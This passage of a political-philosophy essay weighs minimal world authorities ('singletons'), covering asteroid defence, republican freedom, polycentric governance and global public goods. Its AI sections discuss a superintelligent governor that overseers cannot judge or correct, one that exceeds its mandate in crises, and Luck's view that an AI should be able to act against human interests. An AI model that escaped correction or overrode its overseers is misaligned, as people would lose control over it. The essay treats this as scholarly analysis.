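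Someone must then decide when there is an emergency. Dufek draws on the legal theorist Carl Schmitt, who held that the sovereign is whoever decides on a state of exception, in which normal rules no longer apply. Asteroids are a permanent hazard, so the exception could become permanent. Those who controlled the defence would limit what governments could do in other areas, because asteroid defence would take priority over everything else.

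The last step concerns money. Protection from asteroids is a global public good, meaning that everyone in the world can benefit from it and one person's use doesn't reduce it for others. Each state can therefore gain by letting others pay. Supporters of the council hope to attract contributors with new technology and commercial benefits, but Dufek expects the technology to spread or be stolen soon. Perhaps 150 of the world's roughly 200 states could fund the defence by themselves, but he worries that they would stop once they saw the others getting away with not paying. His argument therefore leads to a global tax, collectors who can impose sanctions, and a body that makes sure the money goes where it is meant to.

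A defender of the council could reply that its agenda would be limited. Dufek objects that this reply assumes a limited body could do the job, which is the question at issue. Dufek also argues that if asteroid defence takes priority over other threats and policies, its effects can't stay within one sector.

The step about priority seems the weakest. People buy fire insurance without making fire their top priority, and a government can pay for telescopes from its ordinary budget. Nikola Schmidt notes in *Planetary Defense* that states already fund astronomical observations and demonstration missions, though they are cautious about truly international governance. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, without a global tax to fund the mission. A rich country may find protection worth buying even if other countries benefit without paying.

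Coordination on asteroid threats has also begun without a world state. *Security, Policy, and Legal Challenges of Planetary Defense* (2025) describes two international groups, the International Asteroid Warning Network and the Space Mission Planning and Advisory Group, whose members share information about threats and possible responses. These arrangements fit the view of contemporary liberal theorists, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mainly think that a world government is not needed to solve global problems.

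But none of these groups has had to order a real deflection. *Enabling Planetary Defense* (2026) uses the recent scare over asteroid 2024 YR4 to argue for international agreements that are ready to operate. It reports that astronomers discovered the asteroid in December 2024 and initially gave it a 1.3% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Later observations ruled out that impact. Had the danger been real, a push that was too weak might have moved the point of impact from one country to another. Dufek's case is much stronger here than it is for telescopes, because someone would have to decide whether to take that risk, and the people in the new path might never have agreed to it.

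### Borrowing, sharing and limiting powers

The best reply to Hobbes and Dufek is that a task may require a power without requiring the top authority to hold it. The separability test is ambiguous on this point, because "without B" could mean that nobody uses the power or only that the singleton doesn't.

A singleton could rely on states for many of the powers it needs. States already license laboratories, guard borders and collect taxes. To prevent engineered pandemics, the singleton might leave this work to them and keep a small staff to check that they do it properly.

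Separate bodies could also share a power so that none of them could use it alone. For example, one body might build the asteroid defences while another decided when to use them. Aerospace Corporation (2018) considers an international agency in which states keep their sensitive technology in strictly separate compartments. A state that did not want to share its technology could contribute money or logistics instead. The Institute of International Relations Prague's *Building Planetary Defense Governance* favours a security community whose members would protect one another from asteroids and share what they learned. In all of these designs, the builders, the funders and the people who decide on a launch could belong to different governments.

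Other powers could expire after a single use. For example, permission to launch might cover one asteroid and end with the mission. This partly addresses Dufek's worry about a permanent emergency, because each dangerous asteroid threatens Earth on a particular date, even though the hazard from asteroids in general never ends. It would work less well for pandemics, because inspectors have to look for germs that nobody has made yet.

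Hamilton had seen borrowed powers fail. Under the Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, Congress could demand as many men and as much money as it judged necessary, and the states had a legal duty to supply them. Hamilton thought experience had shown that their sense of duty was not enough, and he concluded that the union must raise its own troops and revenue and apply its laws directly to individuals. A singleton that relied on national inspectors could have the same problem. A government might protect a favoured laboratory or hire too few inspectors, and the singleton might not find out until after a release.

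A singleton that borrowed its powers from governments would have one great advantage over Congress under the Articles of Confederation, which could not make a state pay. A singleton can defeat any challenger, so if a government withheld its inspectors, the singleton could send its own, with soldiers if necessary. Governments would know this, which could make borrowed powers much more dependable and let the singleton keep a small staff and a short mandate. But they would be cooperating under the threat of a force that could also take away everything the mandate had left to them.

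## The case that capability matters more than mandate

If an authority could seize everything it has left to others, its mandate protects people only as long as the authority respects it. Critics who make this argument can accept that a singleton might have one function and hardly any officials, but they object to the force it holds in reserve.

### Why a narrow mandate can require more force

Every singleton has to block rivals, which takes far more strength than defeating any one of them. If a hundred states had armies of equal size, an authority with an army five times as large could defeat any single state but might lose to an alliance of ten. To be certain of beating every alliance, it would have to be stronger than all hundred states together. In practice some states would distrust one another or stay out of the fight, so a smaller force would probably keep the authority fairly safe.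 But Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, including a general uprising.

An authority with a narrow mandate may need more capability than one with a wide mandate. Clark and Sohn's plan for world law would have disarmed every state, so even a modest World Peace Force might have been enough, with no national armies to face. A singleton that lets states keep their armies, arms factories and laboratories has to be able to defeat whatever they produce.

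This kind of strength is hard to confine to one use, as the examples of taxes and the fishing treaty suggested. But many occupying armies have found it easier to win a war than to run the conquered country, so an authority without clerks or police would depend on frightened governments to manage daily life.

### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit explains in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* why people might object to such a capability even if nobody ever uses it. He defends a "republican" idea of freedom that goes back to ancient Rome. The Romans thought that a slave with a kindly master was still unfree, because he could do as he pleased only while the master let him. Pettit calls this relationship domination. One agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices more or less at will, for example by removing an option, attaching a penalty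 to it or deceiving the other about it.

Isaiah Berlin, who thought of freedom as the absence of interference, compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close them, even one who is generous or would rather not have the role.

Pettit cares most about power over basic liberties, such as speech, association, movement and choice of occupation. He does not object to every inequality of power. He thinks people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

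Suppose a singleton's only job is to prevent engineered plagues, and in three hundred years it has never closed a newspaper. A publisher in Lima runs a weekly paper that calls for abolishing the singleton. On Berlin's view, she is free to publish because nobody interferes with her. On Pettit's view, she publishes with the singleton's permission, because it could close the paper and nobody could stop it. The singleton's charter forbids it to close newspapers, but a court's ruling would help her only if the singleton chose to obey.

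Pettit has the same worry about ordinary states, since a state strong enough to protect its citizens is probably strong enough to dominate them. He thinks citizens can avoid this if they share control of the government equally, through means such as elections, independent courts and a free press. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that this only moves the problem, because citizens strong enough to resist their government are also strong enough to dominate any individual among them.

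Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, answers a similar objection from the philosopher Niko Kolodny by distinguishing actual agents from possible ones. A woman's neighbours could perhaps overpower her if they joined forces, but nobody has that power over her until they form a group that knows it can do this. The same distinction helps to explain what would change if a singleton formed. The rest of the world could in theory unite tomorrow and overrun China, but no agent now exists that can decide to do it. If all the states merged into a singleton, it could make that decision.

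Uruguay might see the change differently, because it has always had to live with stronger states. A singleton that stopped great powers from bullying small ones would reduce one kind of domination but create another. Whether people gained overall would depend on who controlled it. Bostrom allows that a singleton's inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it does. His definition also permits leaders whom voters can dismiss, since the top agency could be the republic as a whole. People living under a foreign superpower, or under a machine accountable to nobody, would have no such control.

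### Liberals who count only actual interference

Many liberals reject Pettit's account of freedom. On what Moen calls the pure negative view, people are free to do something as long as nobody prevents them, and another agent's unused power does not by itself make them unfree. A singleton that never exceeded its mandate would then take away only the freedom to do what it forbids, such as building a plague.

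*Freedom and Actual Interference* (Goldwater 2020) explains that Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend this view, still think a kindly master's slave is unfree, because the master would probably interfere if the slave stopped being subservient. On their account, the loss of freedom depends on how probable interference is. If a singleton had one chance in a thousand of turning tyrannical in a given century, people might reasonably accept it as protection against a plague that had one chance in ten of killing most of them. Pettit agrees that the probability matters, but he objects separately to being in someone's power, however unlikely interference is.

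Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, asks whether domination and the loss of negative freedom are the same thing or only tend to occur together. It is hard to tell among humans, because people with unchecked power have so often used it. A machine with total power and almost no chance of misusing it would dominate its subjects with little loss of their negative freedom, so liberals and republicans would have to disagree about whether those subjects were free.

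Goldwater thinks Carter and Kramer concede too much. He argues that a prison wall interferes even with a prisoner who sits still, and that a law interferes even with people who never break it. By this reasoning, a ban on engineered germs interferes with everyone all the time. But Goldwater also argues that a law can increase freedom overall by preventing worse interference. His examples apply less well to the publisher in Lima, since neither a wall nor a law restricts her.

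*Domination and Freedom* (Boccacci, 2023) proposes, as a compromise, that domination lowers the value of people's freedom rather than the amount they have. This seems to fit the newspaper publisher's case well. She can print whatever she likes, but she can't build her life around the newspaper as confidently as someone nobody could silence.

### A friendly machine

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's argument to a superintelligent AI that wishes us well. He starts from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that, if we are lucky, computers might keep us as pets, and replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. A democratic government has to listen to its citizens because they could ultimately overthrow it, but a superintelligence could presumably defeat any attempt to overthrow it. To leave people free, it would have to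 be unable to act against their interests, not merely unwilling. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence.

*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) points out that the same reasoning would give people a reason to hope that a benevolent God does not exist. Luck then imagines that humans grow so decadent and fearful that they set out to attack advanced alien civilisations. They go on to destroy or dominate all sentient life unless their AI can act against human interests, in which case it stops them. Luck prefers that the AI stop them, and he concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to interfere for the right reasons, which is roughly the power parents have over their children.

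Luck is right that freedom from domination might not outweigh every other concern. Anyone who would accept a singleton to prevent a plague agrees with him. But people would have to decide whether to trust the AI before they knew how it would use its power, and Luck says he is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent.

### Rost's test of a bounded superintelligence

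Perhaps people could rely on rules as well as trust. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines what he calls bounded superintelligent authority, which has to meet five conditions:

- An artificial system far more capable than any human or human institution, across many areas of government, has a defined role.
- A constitution limits its authority to a specified domain, such as monitoring existential risks or verifying a treaty.
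- National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything else.
- Human institutions have constitutional means to restrain, suspend, replace or dissolve it.
- Its authority requires periodic renewal.

Rost also assumes that the machine is at least trying to do its job. The result is close to a minimal singleton with a machine at the top, although a singleton might be able to ignore the override.

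He judges the arrangement on six dimensions and treats each as a necessary condition. He calls a failure structural if it would persist however people built the machine.

| Dimension | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Overseers can see what it does, demand reasons and impose sanctions | Failure that technical progress might fix |
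| Corrigibility | Humans can correct it or shut it down | Failure that technical progress might fix, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest and restrain it | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels cannot do the job | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Institutional resilience | The wider system keeps working if it breaks down | Structural failure that better design might fix |

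Subsidiarity fails because the machine's mandate tends to grow. Legislatures that see it doing well may give it more work, each time by a proper vote, so Rost suggests a rigid constitution. In a crisis the machine may exceed its mandate, and people may approve afterwards because it succeeded. For this he suggests emergency rules agreed beforehand. The boundaries between domains are also blurred, so the machine can often find a reason to act just outside its own, and he suggests an independent body to settle them. Resilience fails because everything depends on a single system, so he suggests using several.

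Rost thinks legitimacy is harder. If a machine's reasoning is merely opaque, engineers may find ways to read it, but if it is incomprehensible, people could not follow it even with full access. He expects it to be incomprehensible, because a machine that governs better than humans by thinking in ways they cannot would lose its advantage if it had to reason as they do.

Domination by a machine singleton has no obvious remedy. Republican theorists usually propose to fix a dominating institution by replacing its officials, narrowing its mandate or strengthening its oversight. None of these removes the cause if the machine dominates people because it is so much more capable than they are. A superpower run by humans would raise only part of this difficulty, because foreigners could understand its president's reasons even if they had no means of stopping him.

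### Why the checks fail together

In a human institution, one check can make up for the weakness of another. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but its governor still has to testify before the legislature, and politicians can appoint someone else. If three checks each miss one abuse in ten and they fail independently, only one abuse in a thousand gets past all three.

Under what Rost calls radical asymmetry, the checks lose this independence because they all rely on the overseers' ability to judge the machine's work. Overseers without that ability cannot tell whether an explanation is honest, whether the results are good or whether there is anything to punish. If each check misses one abuse in ten and all three miss the same ones, together they still miss one in ten. Rost finds the same pattern across legitimacy, accountability and non-domination, which require people to understand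 the machine, evaluate it and contest its decisions.

Rost considers the objection that he decided the result in advance by applying standards from democratic theory to something he defines as far beyond human abilities. He replies that the same standards give varied results for existing institutions. Central banks, for instance, largely satisfy accountability, while the use of a secret algorithm in criminal sentencing partly fails on legitimacy. This shows that some institutions can meet the standards, but it hardly answers the objection, which was about superhuman machines. Rost also calls an asymmetry radical only when overseers can no longer judge the agent well enough to keep the usual checks working, so the failure of those checks almost follows from the definition.

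He is more convincing when he accepts that his standards carry commitments and asks, for each failure, whether the fault lies with the machine or with theories that have always assumed minds are roughly equal. Whether overseers would be unable to judge a machine capable of holding the top position is then a factual question. Checking is often easier than inventing. For example, doctors can confirm that a vaccine works without knowing how a machine designed it. Rost himself suggests restricting the machine to areas where people can judge it by results. Preventing plagues might not be one of them, because a century without a plague could be due to the machine or to luck.

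### Several enforcers

Rost's analysis assumes a single machine, but he notes that several superintelligent systems with different objectives might check one another. Suppose three machines share the job of preventing plagues, and none can use force unless another agrees. If one went wrong, it could do little by itself.

Whether the three machines would still be a singleton depends on how they settled disagreements. Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic", and a country with a separate parliament and supreme court still has one government. If they always accepted a two-to-one vote as final, the machines would form a single decision-making agency. If each kept enough force to defy the others, the world would have three rival powers at the top, and they could start the kind of arms race a singleton is supposed to prevent.

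The vote would protect people only while the machines disagreed about whether to overstep. Pettit describes a café full of hostile racists, who dominate a newcomer if each knows that the others would back him up. Two machines that knew they could rely on each other would have the same kind of power over everyone else. Machines built in similar ways might also make the same mistake, and then three votes would be little better than one. People who could not follow one superhuman mind would struggle to judge a disagreement among three, though the disagreement would at least show them that something was wrong.

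### Tools that are good for one thing

An enforcer would be less threatening if its tools worked poorly for any other purpose. A network that tests sewage for engineered viruses would not help much in finding dissidents, and a vaccine stockpile cannot be used to attack a parliament.

Pettit gives the example of a local council that hires lifeguards to watch a beach. The lifeguards have ready-made plans for a few emergencies, such as a swimmer caught in a current or drifting towards rocks, whereas the council can make new plans for whatever arises. The lifeguards would dominate the swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. Their job does not require that power, and their equipment, a boat and a rope, does not give it to them.

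Some tools built for one purpose can serve others. A rocket that can push an asteroid away from Earth might be able to push another one towards it, and an agency that owned the only vaccine could demand almost anything in return for doses.

Specialised tools would not be enough to keep a singleton in power, because a rival, unlike a natural hazard, can study the singleton's plans and work around them. An agency with only sewage tests and vaccines could still do valuable work if states supplied whatever force it needed, but it would not be the top authority.

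## The case for doing without a single top authority

Some critics think the world can get most of what it needs from many separate authorities and agreements between states. They also think even a very small singleton would destroy something valuable, because no society would be left outside it.

### Decay without competitors

The economist Robin Hanson asks in *Will World Government Rot?* why some systems improve with age while others decay. Software is his clearest example of decay. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new hardware, once-separate parts come to depend on one another. Further changes become harder, so people make fewer of them. Reorganising the code helps for a while, but eventually programmers replace the program with a new one. Hanson thinks legal systems decay in much the same way, apart from occasional simplifications such as the emperor Justinian's overhaul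 of Roman law.

Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, though they are no more likely to cease to exist in a given year. Industries with many varied firms keep innovating, while those with very few innovate much less. Hanson thinks strict regulation, coordinated across the world, can limit innovation in a similar way, and he blames it for the rising cost of nuclear power. Empires also rise and fall. In 2023 he also cited a study of premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, who found that a state's risk of ending rose for about two centuries after its founding and then levelled off.

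This evidence is uneven. Old firms may grow slowly because they already have most of the customers they can get. The two papers Hanson cites on concentrated industries concern an "inverted U", in which innovation peaks at a moderate level of competition, so adding rivals can reduce it. All these firms and empires also had rivals, which a singleton would lack. This makes Hanson's worry more serious. When an old firm stagnates, a newer one can take its customers and keep the industry improving, but a stagnant singleton would have no rival ready to replace it.

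A minimal singleton would leave firms, universities and governments competing beneath it. Hanson wonders whether it would be enough to keep global governance very simple and modular, and a short mandate would help keep it simple. But the enforcer could still decay. Suppose it starts by inspecting every machine that makes DNA. Eighty years later, people can make dangerous germs without those machines, but the inspectors go on counting the machines because their training and budgets depend on it. When a national police force falls this far behind, people can see it by comparing the force with those of neighbouring countries, but they would have nobody to compare the singleton's inspectors with.

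### Competence with the wrong goals

Hanson used to take some comfort in expecting that a world government built on present forms of government would manage badly, meet resistance and probably not last long. *Beware Competent World Govt* describes a possibility that worries him more, involving futarchy, a system he invented in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. He had hoped that a large government tied to the right long-term goal could prevent civilisation from collapsing.

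He then realised that futarchy could serve a bad goal just as well. A world futarchy whose goal was to preserve itself as long as possible while pleasing its residents might be very effective at stopping rivals. Meanwhile, cultural change could shrink its comfortable population until nobody was left.

A minimal singleton could still preside over this decline, even though it would not be trying to please anyone. It would have to be good at blocking rivals, but it would have no duty to act on a shrinking population unless that was on its list of functions. Lower-level units might escape the decline on their own, since the singleton would leave their customs and family policies alone, but they would have to avoid growing so fast that the singleton mistook them for a challenger.

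### No exit

Ilya Somin, a law professor, supports free trade and a strong presumption in favour of open borders, and he opposes world government for some of the same reasons. In his essay for the Cato Institute, he argues that people often choose a government better by moving than by voting. One vote almost never changes an election, so most voters have little reason to study policy. Someone who moves to another country is sure to get a different government, so they have a good reason to learn about it first. World elections would worsen voters' ignorance, because people would have to judge policy for places they knew almost nothing about.

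Under a minimal singleton, people could still move from Peru to Portugal, and both governments could still compete for them with lower taxes or better schools. Somin grants that a world government might make moving easier by removing barriers at national borders. People could not escape the top authority's rules by moving, but few would want to escape a ban on building plagues. Being unable to leave would become a serious loss if the list of rules grew, and Somin expects crises to make it grow.

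Somin also worries that a world government could become a dictatorship. He imagines a democratic one with a 1% chance of doing so each year. Over a century, that makes the chance of dictatorship about 63%, not the 37% he gives, which is the chance that democracy survives. The 1% is only an illustration, and he thinks full-blown global totalitarianism is much less likely than not in the next century or two.

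Free societies helped end the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century by defeating Nazi Germany in war and giving people in Eastern Europe an example to follow. A world dictatorship would have no such rivals. If it alone had nuclear weapons, nobody could deter it from using them on a rebellious city. This danger applies to a minimal singleton as much as to a large one, because both must be able to defeat every challenger.

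### Many overlapping authorities

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people solve common problems without putting one authority in charge of everything. She called such arrangements polycentric, meaning that many authorities of different sizes make their own rules, often for overlapping areas. For example, a village water committee, a city, a regional agency and a treaty between two countries might all govern the same river.

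In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom examined communities that had looked after a shared resource for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Neighbours could easily check this, and the official who fined offenders kept half the money. Her studies of American police showed that the best size for an authority depends on the task. Small and medium-sized departments often served neighbourhoods better than large ones, but it made sense for several departments to share a crime laboratory.

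When authorities overlap, one may catch what another misses. They can also try different rules and copy the ones that work. In a 2009 paper on climate change, Ostrom argued that cities and countries need not wait for a global treaty before cutting emissions, partly because cuts also bring local benefits such as cleaner air. She acknowledged that some would free ride and that polluting businesses might move to places with looser rules.

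Törbel is an encouraging example, but its farmers knew one another and could see each other's cows. A government that suspects a foreign laboratory of making weapons has neither advantage. Many of Ostrom's communities also lived under a state that could protect them from invaders and settle disputes they could not settle themselves, while states have no comparable authority above them.

Somin's alternative is cooperation between a few major powers. The United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China produce most greenhouse gas emissions, so an agreement among them could achieve a great deal even if everyone else free rode. Each would also know that if it left, the agreement would probably collapse. Somin cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which greatly reduced the pollution that was damaging the ozone layer, as a wider voluntary agreement that worked.

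### Three initiatives in 2026

In November 2026, political leaders put forward three loose arrangements for advanced AI, a possibly dangerous technology. On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call, whose text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. A week later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) outlines the plan.

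| Initiative | Functions it covers | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Evaluating advanced models, reporting serious incidents, making sure developers can shut models down, and clarifying who is responsible for large-scale damage | Left to national authorities; signatories will only explore an international mechanism for sharing incident reports |
| UN framework | Common safety measures and testing, transparency, independent oversight, and help for countries that need it | None yet; Guterres asked states to begin discussions |
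| Manchester Compact | Keeping AI under human control, disclosing risks and incidents, checking developers independently, and keeping AI away from people who would misuse it | None announced |

The first list of Paris signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six governments and ten companies. Two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). But Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign on the day. American reservations and Chinese ambitions also complicate the Manchester Compact, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*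 (2026) reports that Britain wants international agreement before any law of its own.

States could enforce such agreements without a top authority by refusing to buy from companies that ignore them. Macron wants companies to accept the Paris principles before they can sell in certain markets. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley wants buyers to have the right to cut off a model in an emergency, as allAfrica reports. These measures might work well on a company that needs foreign customers, but they would do little to stop a government from secretly building a dangerous system for its own use.

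All three initiatives seek common standards, which make test results easier to compare. But if all countries use the same tests, they will miss the same dangers. According to Hanson, policy is already converging informally in fields such as medicine, finance and nuclear power, because officials are reluctant to stray far from an international consensus. A world with many authorities could therefore lose much of its room to experiment without forming a singleton.

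### Resilience

Societies can also prepare to survive the disasters they fail to prevent. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make this case for AI in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urge governments to reform their institutions.

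Resilience suits a world of many authorities because each can start building it without the others' permission. A city that can run its waterworks by hand is safer from cyberattacks whatever happens elsewhere. Good defences can also change which inventions threaten civilisation. A germ that would kill 20% of people in an unprepared world might kill 2% in a world with clean indoor air and fast vaccine production. That would still be a terrible disaster, but the death toll would be far below the 15% that Bostrom counts as devastation.

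But people have to install these defences before an attack, and in most of the places where it could spread. A vaccine does not protect a country that cannot make or buy enough doses. If anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, no likely improvement in hospitals or shelters would save cities.

### One determined defector

Supporters of a singleton can reply that polycentric arrangements cannot reliably stop a determined defector when a single defection is catastrophic. Suppose 200 states each have a 99.9% chance of getting through a century without releasing a germ that devastates civilisation. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one state fails is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If a second authority worked inside every state and caught nine in ten failures, the risk would fall to about 2%. But a government that wanted to build the germ would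 keep the second authority out. Other states would then have to stop it with sanctions or force, and they might disagree or act too late. Trying different arrangements to see which work would not help much either, because the first failure would be catastrophic.

Somin's group of major powers would be close to the stable alliance of leading powers that Bostrom counts as a singleton if it could reliably overrule every state, including each of its members. If it could not overrule its members, it would have no sure way to stop one of them from defecting.

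How much this matters depends partly on how likely such a defection is. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, Hanson writes that he has not seen data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the lethality of weapons grew faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. This is a reason to doubt that the danger has been growing steadily, but it is little evidence about the chance of a sudden invention of the kind Bostrom fears.

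Hanson also warns against designing institutions around extreme cases, because unlikely disasters that call for more governance are hard to weigh against unlikely disasters that governance might cause. Somin accepts that a world government could be the only solution to some grave danger, but he wants people to weigh that danger against the danger of tyranny. A singleton with the only nuclear weapons could itself commit the single catastrophic act, and no other state could stop it.

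## Which global public goods need a central authority

Governments protected the ozone layer by agreement, but an agreement might not stop one of them from secretly making a germ that kills billions. Protection from either danger is a global public good, though each depends on the efforts of separate states in a different way. Cuts in a banned chemical still help even if one state goes on using it, whereas if one state lets a plague escape, it may not matter how careful the others were.

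In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Jack Hirshleifer (1983) noted that economists had usually treated a community's supply of a public good as the sum of its members' contributions, and he added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, and under the best-shot rule, it gets as much as its largest contributor does. In *Why Cooperate?*, Scott Barrett (2007) applied the idea to states and described five classes of global public good.

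In the table, *xᵢ* is the contribution of state *i* and *X* is the total supplied. The formulas for the last two classes are simplifications.

| Class | Total supplied | Case | Least authority that has worked or would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | *X* = max *xᵢ* | Deflecting an asteroid | One capable state that is willing to pay |
| Weakest link | *X* = min *xᵢ* | Eradicating smallpox | An agency that coordinates national campaigns, with money from abroad |
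| Aggregate effort | *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *xₙ* | Protecting the ozone layer, limiting climate change | For ozone, a treaty with payments and trade restrictions; for climate, probably something stronger than the Kyoto Protocol |
| Mutual restraint | *X* = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *rₙ*, where *rᵢ* is 1 if state *i* holds back and 0 if it doesn't | Ending nuclear tests | An agreement among the states able to test, with ways to detect cheating |
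| Coordination | *X* = the largest number of states using the same standard | Choosing languages for air traffic control | A body that sets standards |

Suppose five states could each deflect an asteroid, and each is 50% likely to do it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody acts is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so the chance that at least one does is about 97%. Now suppose 195 states must all keep a dangerous germ locked up, and each is 99% likely to comply, again independently. The chance that all of them comply is 0.99¹⁹⁵, or about 14%. For a 90% chance, each state would have to be about 99.95% likely to comply.

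### Free riding and other failures

Hirshleifer's conclusion seems to point the other way. He argued that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and best-shot goods more. If villagers each maintain one stretch of a dyke, someone who neglects their own can't rely on the neighbours, because the water will come in at the lowest point. But if the village needs only one person to ring a flood bell, everyone can leave it to somebody else. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this prediction in experiments where players contributed in turn, and the results strongly supported it (*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, 1989).

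In the asteroid example, suppose each of *N* states gains *b* if anyone acts, and acting costs *c*. If each state independently acts with the same probability, and none can do better by changing its own, the chance that nobody acts is (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)). If *c* is half of *b*, that chance is 25% with two states and about 42% with five. Each of the five acts only about 16% of the time, because each is counting on the other four. The 97% figure applies only if states don't respond to one another in this way.

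When a good needs only one provider, governments can talk and one of them can agree to provide it. They have more trouble with weakest-link goods, because free riding isn't the only reason a state might fail to do its part. Hirshleifer's argument works best for villagers who all want to prevent a flood and can all help build the dike. Some states can't afford to guard their laboratories, and a few people might want to cause a catastrophe.

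### Asteroids and smallpox

In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett argues that for a good that is either present or absent, the state that benefits most will probably be willing to pay alone if its own gain exceeds the whole cost. This was true of the United States and polio vaccines, which an American charity funded for Americans and the rest of the world then used. If no state gains enough by itself but several do together, they have to share the cost, as European countries did when they founded the physics laboratory CERN.

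An asteroid big enough to wreck a continent would easily meet the first condition for any rich country in its path. South Africa's G20 Presidency was therefore too sweeping when it wrote that no country can provide global public goods alone. This still leaves open the question 2024 YR4 raised about who may shift the risk onto other people.

Eradicating smallpox meant eliminating it in every country, so failure in one would have defeated the whole campaign. The disease still killed between 1.5 and 2 million people in 1967. Barrett reports that eradication cost about $98 million in international aid and saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year. At a discount rate of 3%, those savings are worth $45 billion, or 459 times the aid. That ratio leaves out spending by the infected countries, which paid about two-thirds of the cost of the work within their borders. Even if including it cut the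 ratio to a third, the return would still be extraordinary.

Countries also had good incentives to eradicate smallpox. They could not all stop vaccinating until the last country with the disease eliminated it, and that country would save money by doing so. Rich countries had already eliminated smallpox. The campaign therefore needed coordination and help for countries that couldn't pay, which the World Health Organization (WHO) could provide without military force.

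Smallpox eradication still nearly failed. A World Health Assembly vote required governments to pay about a third of the aid, but they were slow to volunteer the rest, even when only the Horn of Africa still had cases. Success may also have depended on a pause in Sudan's civil war, which the WHO had no power to arrange. Earlier attempts to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria all failed. A stronger authority wouldn't necessarily have prevented those failures, since yellow fever, for example, also lives in monkeys.

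Smallpox eradication is an imperfect guide to controlling engineered germs because people who make germs can deliberately hide them from inspectors. Eradication also had to succeed only once, whereas an authority that guards against new germs must succeed every year. Barrett classes defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good and expects states to spend too little on prevention. Each state gets only part of the benefit of guarding its own laboratories and can't rely on others to guard theirs, so it has a reason to stockpile vaccines instead.

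### Why the ozone treaty worked

A few defectors do limited harm to aggregate-effort goods. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, points out that the world could limit climate change without Monaco or Montenegro. But it would need most of the large emitters, and each of them would like the others to bear the cost.

The United States had a strong reason to cut its use of ozone-destroying chemicals even if no other country did. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that acting alone would bring Americans benefits worth 65 times the cost. But acting alone would mostly have delayed the ozone loss. The agency expected the world to lose 50% of its ozone by 2100 with no controls, 49% if only the United States acted, and 1.2% under the Montreal Protocol.

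The protocol gave other countries reasons to join. It took effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. It restricted trade between members and outsiders in the chemicals and in some products containing them. From 1990 it also paid developing countries the extra cost of complying. A country therefore lost more by staying out as more of its trading partners joined. Barrett describes this as turning a prisoners' dilemma, in which each country does best by cheating whatever the others do, into a coordination game, in which each wants to join if enough others have.

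A trade threat works only if it is severe enough to hurt the target and the target believes it. The Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade in ozone-depleting substances was credible because members stood to gain from carrying it out. If they had traded freely with non-members, factories could have moved to those countries and kept polluting. Somin cites Montreal as a success for voluntary cooperation, and it was, although staying out was expensive.

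The same method has worked less well elsewhere. Members of an Atlantic tuna agreement restricted trade with countries that overfished, so the threat was credible. But the agreement had only about 35 members, so offenders could still sell to many other countries. The Kyoto Protocol set emissions cuts only for rich countries and gave them little reason to comply. When the United States stayed out, the others went ahead without it, because abandoning their own cuts to punish it would have hurt them too.

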